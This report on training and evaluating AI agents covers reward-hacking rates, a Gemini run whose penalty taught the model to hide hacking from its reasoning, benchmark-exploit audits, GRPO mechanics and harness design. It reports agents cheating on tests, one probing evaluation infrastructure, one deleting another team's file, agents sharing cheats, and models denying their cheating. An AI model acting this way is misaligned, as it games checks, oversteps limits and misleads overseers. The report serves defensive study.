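A shortcut learned in training is harder to remove because it is part of the model's weights. Fixing the verifier stops the shortcut from being rewarded again but doesn't undo what the model has already learned. The habit may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian, mentions research Anthropic published in August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

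An agent can also find a shortcut during a test, without any change to its weights. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security task that was impossible because its developers had misconfigured it. The agent kept looking for another way to succeed, and eventually tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Evaluators can discard the score and fix the task, but they still have to ask whether the agent would behave the same way elsewhere.

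The record of one attempt rarely shows whether the agent learned its shortcut in training or improvised it, but comparisons between models give some indication. In AISI's tests, more capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a lot. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the model DeepSeek v4 Pro in a long coding environment, raises the possibility that gaming a task is part of a wider tendency to bluff, or that both have another cause, such as the developer's priorities. If either explanation is right, a developer could remove every known shortcut from a training set and still have a model that looks for new ones.

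### How often agents cheat

The widest current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security startup launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives each one's share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The published rates include:

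| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. But the developer can't explain all of the variation, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

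With only 25 scenarios, small differences in cheating rates don't mean much. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, so a rate of 4.1% could come almost entirely from one scenario or from occasional cheating across many. The gap between 4% and 50% is too large to explain this way.

Gray Swan's definition also covers more than attempts to fool a grader, including reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but a verifier that measured only free space would have passed the run.

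AISI's figures come from its security evaluations, where the agent must find a string hidden in a simulated computer system. The agent may hack, but only within a stated scope. AISI counts any action that falls outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. A language model monitor reads each attempt and flags violations. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. The rates cover attempted cheating, so they don't show how many scores were wrong.

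Agents may cheat much more when they can see one another's work. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In one experiment, Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when their team's shared record was still empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

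Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection gives little protection, although 34% is about the same as the rate in the first round with an empty record. It is still far above the 2% among agents without a cheating neighbour in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated.

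The effect also carried over to new work. When agents moved on to a different problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Removing the cheat from the shared record is therefore not enough once other agents have read it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describe cheating that spread in an actual OpenAI evaluation, where about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another.

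Gray Swan's benchmark measures runs on ordinary tasks, AISI's study measures attempts to break the rules of a hacking exercise, and Vaid's experiments measure the effect of a particular message or example. A model's rate in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence about its rate in another, and Vaid's results suggest that a single sentence about what counts as acceptable might change a model's rate.

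### The accident in Google's training run

The effect of penalising shortcuts depends on which parts of a model's output the penalty covers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

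Those last two figures are shares of the shortcuts, not of all attempts. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Someone who searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would have seen it decline and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

The calculation at the start of this section helps to explain the result. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it. Giving up the shortcut often means losing the reward for passing the tests, while not writing about it leaves the reward intact. Attempts that use the shortcut without mentioning it therefore earn the most reward, and training makes them more common.

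In a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning hacking in the other run, although it rests on one small run outside production and one comparison. A larger model or a penalty of a different strength could give different results.

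Feedback should therefore score what the agent did and leave its reasoning out of the reward, so that the reasoning keeps some value as evidence. Developers also have to check exactly which text each grader receives, since the leak at Google was an accident and the falling word counts would have looked like success. This check matters most with model judges, which can easily receive the full record of an attempt by default.

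Penalising actions carries a milder form of the same danger. If a monitor detects 70% of shortcuts and each detection lowers the reward, the agent gets the highest reward from the kinds of shortcut in the other 30%. Using the monitor's findings to repair tasks, and keeping those findings out of the reward, is safer but slower, and the agent keeps learning from the faulty tasks until they are repaired. Developers could also drop suspicious attempts from training. This removes the reward for detected shortcuts without adding a penalty, but undetected shortcuts are still rewarded.

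### Benchmarks that an agent can pass without solving

Auditors can look for exploitable flaws in a benchmark before any agent uses them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which has a coding agent attack benchmarks automatically. The coding agent first maps how a benchmark runs and where its grader handles anything that the tested agent can influence. It then searches for flaws of eight known types. Finally, it tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The attack must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested agent.

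Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, websites, desktop programs and the command line. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, and it found 219 separate flaws. Most of the flaws come from a few design decisions, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment, leaving answers where the agent can reach them, or trusting results that the agent could have altered. Some flaws are harmful only in combination with others.

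The audit measures whether an agent could cheat, so its results don't imply that published scores are fraudulent. BenchJack was instructed to cheat and could study the benchmark's code first. An ordinary agent has neither those instructions nor that access, and Gray Swan's lowest rates suggest that some models seldom take a shortcut even when one exists. But readers can't tell from a score alone whether the agent took a shortcut, and a model that did so on every task would look like the best on the leaderboard.

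Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks. One part of the system attacks the benchmark, another fixes the flaws the attack exposed, and the cycle repeats. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%. For WebArena and OSWorld, the share reached zero within three rounds. Repairing tasks one at a time is unlikely to be enough when the basic design is at fault, for example when the grader has to trust a machine that the agent controls.

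A benchmark that BenchJack can no longer exploit may still have flaws that another attacker would find. It may also misjudge honest work. Stricter checks could make these misjudgments more common if they reject unusual but correct solutions, so each repair needs a new test with the reference solution and, ideally, several other correct solutions.

### Defences and their costs

Developers have several partial defences, and most are useful at more than one stage:

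| Defence | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Grading outside the agent's reach | A clean sandbox for every graded attempt | Training and evaluation |
| Hidden tests | Writing more tests and keeping them secret | Both, but secrecy lasts longer in evaluation |
| An agent that does nothing | One grading run per task, without a model | Both, before first use |
| Planted shortcuts | Extra construction work on each task | Mainly evaluation |
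| Reading transcripts | Expert time, or model calls for every attempt | Evaluation, and samples from training |
| Repeated repair | New audits, and new runs of old agents | Both |

Grading in a separate, clean sandbox stops an agent from altering the tests or the recorded results. At Amazon, waiting for the clean sandbox took only a small part of each training step. However, the grader always has to receive some of the agent's output, and it must treat that output as untrusted. Separation also doesn't fix a weak test, which will accept a bad program in any sandbox.

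Hidden tests make it harder to score well with a program that works only on the test cases. Developers can also compare an agent's results on hidden and visible tests. Suppose an agent passes the visible tests on 90% of tasks and the hidden ones on 70%. Ordinary bugs account for some of the 20-point gap, but if the gap widens during training, the agent is probably learning to pass the visible tests without doing the task. If hidden tests determine the reward during training, the agent can adapt to them without ever reading them, so developers need some tests that never contribute to the reward.

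The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. The developer starts each task, submits no work, runs the verifier and investigates any pass. This would have exposed the τ-bench airline tasks that accept empty replies. Where refusing is the right decision, the developer has to check something besides the database, such as whether the agent gave the customer a correct explanation. Running a do-nothing agent won't reveal loopholes that require the agent to act.

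*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or model having to judge. Efroni also varied how much the prompt revealed about the shortcut, to test whether a warning works against kinds of cheating it doesn't mention. The method counts uses of the planted shortcuts reliably but can't count uses of others that the agent discovers. It is less suitable for training, because a model rewarded for avoiding the planted shortcuts might learn to recognise them and continue to use the rest.

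Transcripts can reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes. NIST, the US standards agency, searches transcripts with an automated tool and has people confirm each case of successful cheating. One category of cheating is solution contamination, in which an agent uses information that would be unavailable in the situation the test imitates. NIST acknowledges that its tool may miss cases, so an agent may have cheated even if the tool finds nothing.

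An agent's own account of its conduct is little help to reviewers. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Misunderstanding of the rules may explain some of this. The models' written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Reviewers therefore have to check what the agent did, command by command.

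At one minute per transcript, one person would need about ten working weeks to read the rollouts from a single step of Xiaomi's training run. Developers can have a model read them instead, but Wang and colleagues point out that such monitors are unreliable, add overhead to every run and can find a flaw only after an agent has used it. In an evaluation, the evaluator can still correct the score after a late discovery, although AISI warns that in the worst case cheating can invalidate the whole evaluation. In training, the model may already have learned the shortcut by the time the flaw is found.

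Repair also takes many rounds. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment, even though models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year. One founder said that checking a grader for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". After each repair to an evaluation, new scores can't be compared with older ones unless someone runs the earlier agents again. In training, developers may have to return to a copy of the model saved before the shortcut spread and repeat the training from there.

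## How scored attempts train a model

A score affects a model only when a training algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights. Many agent projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task.

### One training step

Every step follows the same sequence:

1. The training software picks a batch of tasks.
2. The current model makes a group of attempts at each task.
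3. The verifier scores every attempt.
4. The software compares each score with the average of its group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in above-average attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in below-average ones.
6. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

If *r* is an attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from its group, the advantage is

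*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Rarer successes get larger advantages. A single success in 64 attempts gets +7.9, while each of the 63 failures gets −0.13.

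Some teams leave out the division. In *GLM-5*, the formula for mathematics and other reasoning problems includes it, but the formula for agent tasks only subtracts the mean, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. Dividing gives more influence to groups in which most attempts succeed or most fail. With division, the absolute values of the advantages in a group of 64 with one success add up to about a quarter of the total for an evenly split group, compared with about a sixteenth without it.

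An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt with that prediction. Li and colleagues explain that the second network takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO replaces the network's prediction with the group's average reward, but needs several attempts at every task.

The software then applies the advantage to each token the model wrote. It skips command output and other text from the environment, since the model didn't choose those words. Let *ρ* be the token's probability under the model being adjusted, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The update tries to increase the average of

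min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*₁, 1 + *ε*₂) *A*),

where "clip" keeps *ρ* between the two limits. *GLM-5* uses 0.2 and 0.28 for its reasoning problems. If a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 10%, the update has no reason to push it above 12.8%. In a failed attempt, it has no reason to push the token below 8%. These limits keep one batch of attempts from changing the model too much.

The changes add up over many steps. In Xiaomi's run, described in *MiMo-V2.6*, each step uses 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, or roughly 110,000 to 150,000 per attempt. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller model's from 48.7% to 65.7%.

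### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

If all attempts in a group fail or all pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. These attempts use as much compute as any others but give the algorithm no information about which behaviour to encourage.

For a task with pass rate *p*, the chance that all *G* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*G*. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts all fail about 27% of the time, and 16 attempts all fail about 72% of the time. The chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*:

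| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may learn to solve the hardest ones after training on the rest. This works better if the tasks require some of the same skills, which another interviewee recommended.

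A developer might replace a task with harder ones once the model passes it about 70% of the time, a figure that comes from one interviewee. The table doesn't explain this threshold, because groups of attempts at a 70% pass rate nearly always include both passes and failures. A more likely reason is that the model has less left to gain from the task, and the same computing time could go to one it rarely solves.

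Very hard tasks also make verifier errors more harmful. Suppose the model solves a task 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. Then about half of the passes are false. GRPO gives a false pass the same large advantage as a real one, so a task near the bottom of the recommended range needs an especially reliable verifier.

Developers can filter tasks before or after the model attempts them. The *GLM-5* team kept reasoning problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes estimating pass rates in advance and removing tasks that were too easy or whose failures were mostly noise. Xiaomi discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. This filter always reflects the model's current ability, but by then the attempts have already used computing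 time.

Another option is to get more information from each group of attempts. Xiaomi's graders compare the passing attempts with one another and favour better and shorter solutions, so two attempts that pass the same tests can get different advantages.

### Altering tasks to suit the model

A developer can rewrite a task of the wrong difficulty instead of discarding it. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the current model's pass rate to choose how to rewrite each command-line task. It can make the task harder, make it easier or vary it at about the same difficulty. Each kind of change can stay within the same skill ("in depth") or move to a neighbouring one ("in breadth"), which gives six options.

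The system predicts the pass rate after each change using fixed assumptions. Making a task harder in depth subtracts 25 percentage points, making it easier adds 25, and varying it changes nothing. For changes in breadth, the shift is 65% as large. If *p̃* is the predicted pass rate, the option's score is

*F* = exp(−(*p̃* − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²)),

which is highest at a pass rate of 50%. Take a task that the model passes 90% of the time. Making it harder in depth gives a predicted rate of 65% and a score of 0.75. Doing so in breadth gives 74% and 0.49, and varying the task leaves it at 90% with a score of 0.14. The system would therefore make the task harder in depth. An optimisation program makes the choice and can also balance skills across a collection, but for a single task this comes close to picking the highest of six scores.

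A language model then rewrites the instruction, input files, reference solution, tests and container together. The task enters training only if its reference solution passes the new tests.

Wu and colleagues compared this system with three fixed recipes. Few-shot prompting writes close variants of a task, Self-Instruct invents related tasks, and Evol-Instruct makes tasks deeper or broader. Each method produced exactly 100 verified tasks, and the same model, Qwen 3.5 35B, trained on each set with GRPO:

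| Training tasks | tb-core (Terminal-Bench tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Envs-FORGE came first on all three benchmarks and improved three smaller models by 6.8 to 8.1 points on tb-core. But most of the gain over the untrained model came from training on new tasks of any kind. Envs-FORGE beat the best fixed recipe by 1.3 to 2.4 points. Its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 2.1 points, or about two of the 89 tasks.

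The comparison also doesn't show which part of the system helped. Envs-FORGE is the only one of the four methods with an explicit option to make tasks easier, so a simple rule such as "simplify whatever the model fails" might have worked as well. Wu and colleagues leave a test without the selection program to future work. They present the 25-point shifts as a way to rank options, not as measurements, and the formula's assumptions are also untested.

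### One score for many actions

A final score of zero doesn't show which action caused the failure. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. Suppose an agent runs 40 commands, finds the bug, and makes the wrong edit at command 31. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If two of the eight attempts in the group passed, all 40 commands in this failed attempt get an advantage of −0.58, including the 30 sensible ones before the mistake. In a successful attempt, pointless commands get +1.73 along with the useful ones.

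GRPO can still work because these errors partly cancel over many attempts. A useful search for the faulty function appears in more successes than failures, so its probability rises on average. But longer tasks need more attempts for the errors to cancel. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) observes that a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as the number of steps grows. Training can also lengthen the attempts. In the Qwen Team's run, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, so one reward had to cover more than twice as many decisions.

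Some mistakes are easy to locate. The Qwen Team checks the format of every tool call and penalises only the tokens in invalid calls. It is harder to decide whether a valid command was a good idea.

*TRACE* (2026) does this by estimating the chance of success before and after each tool call. If *V_t* is the estimate before call *t*, the call's credit is based on

*V*_{*t*+1} − *V_t*.

If a search finds a relevant document and raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the search gets a credit of +0.4. If the agent then follows a misleading link and the estimate drops to 0.1, that call gets −0.5. The credits add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first, so an agent can't collect extra credit by going back and forth. TRACE combines these credits with the usual advantage from the final verdict. In tests on long search tasks, training started to improve earlier and levelled off sooner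 than with the final reward alone.

*GraphHCA* (2026) uses the ratio of the two chances instead of the difference. An action that raises the chance of success from 2% to 4% gets the same credit as one that raises it from 40% to 80%. This gives more credit to early progress on a hard task, but small errors in a low estimate can change the ratio a lot.

A different approach is to use step-level credit only where it seems reliable. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the individual step. The mixture for each step depends on the probability the model gave to its own response, so the method needs no extra attempts. It had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with models of 1.5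 and 7 billion parameters. Both environments are small, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on repairs that take hundreds of commands.

Step-level scores can also let an agent learn from groups in which every attempt fails. *TRCA* (2026) scores individual steps with a rubric, and those scores become the main source of learning in such groups. This could make harder tasks usable for training, although the agent may learn to satisfy the rubric without getting closer to a solution.

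*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual tokens. It first collects rules for recovering from tool failures by comparing successful and failed attempts. During training, for each token the agent wrote, the software computes the probability with and without the relevant rule in the input. If the rule makes a token much less likely, the token probably belonged to a mistake, and training discourages it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, higher than the other methods in the comparison. The model had also learned from recovery examples before this stage, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of token-level credit.

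### Slow rollouts and old attempts

Rollouts are slow because a model generates tokens one after another and has to wait whenever a command runs. The weight update is easier to speed up because it can process all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel. Even so, reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's larger model used about as much compute on weight updates (43.5%) as on rollouts (43.8%). Grading used the remaining 12.7%.

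Synchronous training leaves GPUs idle while the slowest attempts finish, and asynchronous training avoids that wait. The *GLM-5* system generates attempts on one set of GPUs and updates the weights on another. The first set runs continuously and sends its attempts to the second whenever enough have accumulated. After a fixed number of updates, the second set copies the new weights back to the first.

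Xiaomi also interrupts attempts that are still running when a batch is full, and resumes them after the model update. Different versions of the model may therefore write the beginning and end of the same attempt. The new version has to reprocess the conversation so far, which takes extra computation.

Asynchronous training also changes which tasks a batch contains. Quick tasks finish first and would otherwise crowd out slow ones, so Xiaomi's software controls the mix.

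The main drawback of asynchronous training is staleness, where the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides staleness into two parts. If an attempt starts under version 10, finishes under version 14 and enters training at version 17, it becomes four versions stale while running and three more while waiting. Shorter queues reduce only the second part, so attempts at long agent tasks go stale even in a well-run system.

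Old attempts distort the update because the current model might no longer write the same tokens. The ratio *ρ* partly corrects for this. If a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it and has 5% now, *ρ* is 0.5 and the token counts half as much. *GLM-5* ignores tokens whose ratio is too far from 1, and drops a whole attempt if its oldest part is too many model versions behind. The limit on age removes long attempts more often than short ones, which may leave the model with less practice on the longest tasks.

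Second, the advantage can be out of date. A success in a group with two passes out of eight gets an advantage of +1.73. If the current model would pass six times out of eight, the same success should get only +0.58. *COPC* (2026) calls this advantage staleness and adds a correction for it, using PPO instead of GRPO. The benefit persisted when attempts were 64 steps out of date, and training ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, filtering attempts by staleness also improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks and kept the time savings.

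Without enough correction, training can collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that training of Llama models was stable as long as staleness multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) stayed below a roughly constant limit. Near that limit, a team that doubles the staleness has to halve the learning rate, so it loses some of the time it gained by not waiting. Above the limit, runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different random seeds collapsed at the same batch, which suggests that the collapses weren't due to chance. It's unclear whether the same rule holds for much larger models and long agent tasks.

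Sandbox crashes complicate the comparison of attempts within a group. The *GLM-5* software removes attempts that ended because the environment crashed. If more than half the group remains, it replaces the removed attempts with copies of valid ones. Otherwise, it drops the whole group.

### Training inside a harness

In all these methods, the model acts through a harness, and the reward depends partly on how well it uses that harness's tools. Developers used to build a simplified harness for training because the harnesses people use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, manage their own conversations and don't expose them to the training program. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts a small program between the harness and the model. This program passes each request to the model and records the exact input and reply as training data, so the harness needs no changes.

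They used it to compare training in one harness with training in several. The harnesses were Codex, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and ZeroClaw, a lighter version of OpenClaw. The model had 30 billion parameters, and the test was ClawEval, a set of everyday tasks involving things like email and help-desk tickets:

| Harnesses used in training | Score in ZeroClaw | Score in OpenClaw | Score in Codex |
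|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone raised the model's score by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, but by only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three harnesses raised the OpenClaw and Codex scores much more, and the ZeroClaw score slightly more. This second run doesn't test transfer, because the model had practised in all three. Some of the gains also came from imitating a stronger model. In the second run, imitation alone brought the Codex score to 21.1%, and reinforcement learning added another 11.4 points.

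Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested harnesses that the model had never used. They divided a harness into five parts: the standing instructions, the tools, the form of the tool output, the handling of the conversation history, and the prescribed way of working. With three versions of each part, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared equally often, and tested on 18 others. The results for a 30-billion-parameter model on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office-style tasks, were:

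| Training | Original harness | 18 unseen variants | Claude Code (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 variants | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one harness lost almost 12 points on the unseen variants, while the model trained in 18 lost one point. Training in more harnesses barely lowered the score in the original one. But some of the variants are artificial. They give the tools meaningless names or add fake tools, and a model trained with such changes should cope better with new combinations of them. The 3.6-point gain in Claude Code probably better reflects what developers can expect in real software.

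More variety didn't always help. With a smaller model and the same amount of training, training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training on the selected 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. Perhaps the model got too little practice with each one.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found much smaller gains. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts from four coding harnesses. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified in those harnesses by 0.48 or 0.77 points, depending on the method. In a fifth harness, not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The choice of harness affected scores far more, with a gap of 7.13 points between the best and worst of the four.

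The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Bai and colleagues collected new attempts throughout training and had 13,500 tasks. Le and colleagues reused a fixed set of attempts at 183 tasks, and their models solved only about 6% of the benchmark. In an extra run, they collected new attempts once, at the halfway point, and saw no clear improvement. Their result is good evidence that variety in harnesses doesn't guarantee transfer, but it may be weak evidence about larger training runs.

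When a model trains in several harnesses, its attempts at a task can be grouped separately by harness or combined. Suppose every attempt passes in one harness and fails in another. If each harness has its own group, all the advantages are zero. A combined group gives the passing attempts a positive advantage, but the model may learn only habits that suit the easier harness. *ClawGym II* (2026) keeps the groups separate when it trains one model in both OpenClaw and Claude Code. Le and colleagues compared the two approaches and found no consistent difference on the harness left out of training.

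*Harness-S* (2026) uses related harnesses to bring out solutions that a model can find there but misses in its main harness. Training then teaches the model to reach those solutions in the main harness. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model also beat the alternatives in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower in both than in the harness it was trained in.

Imitation has similar limits. The Qwen Team found that training on more attempts from one harness kept improving results in that harness but transferred weakly to others. Attempts from OpenHands, which is highly specialised for software repair, helped little in SWE-agent, while attempts from SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands. Varying only the format of the tool calls, with the same amount of data, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified.

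There is less evidence on unseen environments, and it often comes from tests that change both the tasks and the tools. Yu and colleagues tested their model on MCP-Atlas, whose tasks were not used in training. Its score rose from 12.4% to 23.6% after imitation and then to 28.1% after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitation. Bai and colleagues tested theirs with Claude Code on PinchBench, a benchmark of research, coding and scheduling tasks. Both the tasks and the harness were new to the model. Training with GRPO in one harness lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 51.5 to 50.3, while training in 18 variants raised it to 59.8.

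## The harness around the model

Developers can also improve an agent by changing its harness, without training the model. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, while the largest commercial ones have about a million lines. Reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are similar for both kinds, though they come from different models and dates. Much of the extra code handles safety, error recovery, cost and add-ons.

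### One turn, step by step

The harness first assembles the context, the model's input text. Standing instructions in the context that were written for one setting can cause unsuitable behavior in another. METR (2026) ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, a harness that people mostly use interactively, on tasks with no human present. The agent still ended many runs with a short report offering the user further help.

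The harness also gives the model a list of tools it can call. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared 13 open-source harnesses, which had between 0 and 37 tools. Tool descriptions take up space in the context, so Claude Code, which has 43 tools, loads some only when needed. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared tool sets with similar capabilities and found that the tools' level of abstraction changed how agents explored and how efficiently they worked.

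When the model replies, the harness extracts the tool call, checks whether it is allowed and runs it. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* recommends a check that blocks destructive commands. Limiting how much one command can do also helps. In a case from *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent building the graphics program POV-Ray used much of its budget on long downloads, then finished even though its own checks kept failing. With an edited harness, it worked in short stages, checked the downloaded files before continuing and fixed the failed check.

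The harness then returns the result. In one METR task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, used most of its queries in a script that never printed the answers, so it learned nothing from those queries. A harness can also add information to a command's output. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shell tool that looks for requirements in nearby files and returns them with the output.

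As the conversation grows, the harness has to shorten it. A simple harness sends the whole history with every call. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 100,000, and the hundred calls together send about 5 million. Rombaut found seven ways of shortening the history, all of which risk losing something the agent needs. A developer's log on RSI-Bench, an anonymous website, describes a harness whose compression deleted every record of the agent's own work, so the agent restarted tasks it had finished. The next version of the harness kept a permanent journal.

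When the model tries to finish, the harness can require a check. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, first drafted an instruction to run the existing tests and fix any failures. But a project may already have failing tests unrelated to the task, and an agent that tries to fix them makes unnecessary edits. The final version tells the agent to fix failures caused by its own change and report the others without trying to fix them.

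Finally, the harness lets the agent continue or stops it. Even mini-SWE-agent limits cost and the number of steps. Without such limits, a failing agent can waste resources. Rombaut cites measurements in which failed attempts used up to four times as much as successful ones. A limit can also cut off an agent that was about to submit, so METR added messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left.

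### Four ways to arrange the loop

The simplest pattern is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which is the loop from the DeepChem repair. Each turn contains some reasoning, one action and its result. Seven of Rombaut's 13 harnesses use this as their main structure, and 11 combine several patterns. Because each action runs as soon as the model proposes it, a bad command takes effect before anything in the loop can check it.

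Triframe, a harness METR built, compares several proposals before acting:

1. An adviser, which is a separate call to the model, suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several raters compare all the proposals.
4. The harness carries out only the action with the highest rating.

With three actors and three raters, every action would take seven model calls instead of one. The extra calls are probably most worthwhile when an action is hard to undo. But the raters have to judge each proposal before anyone knows its result.

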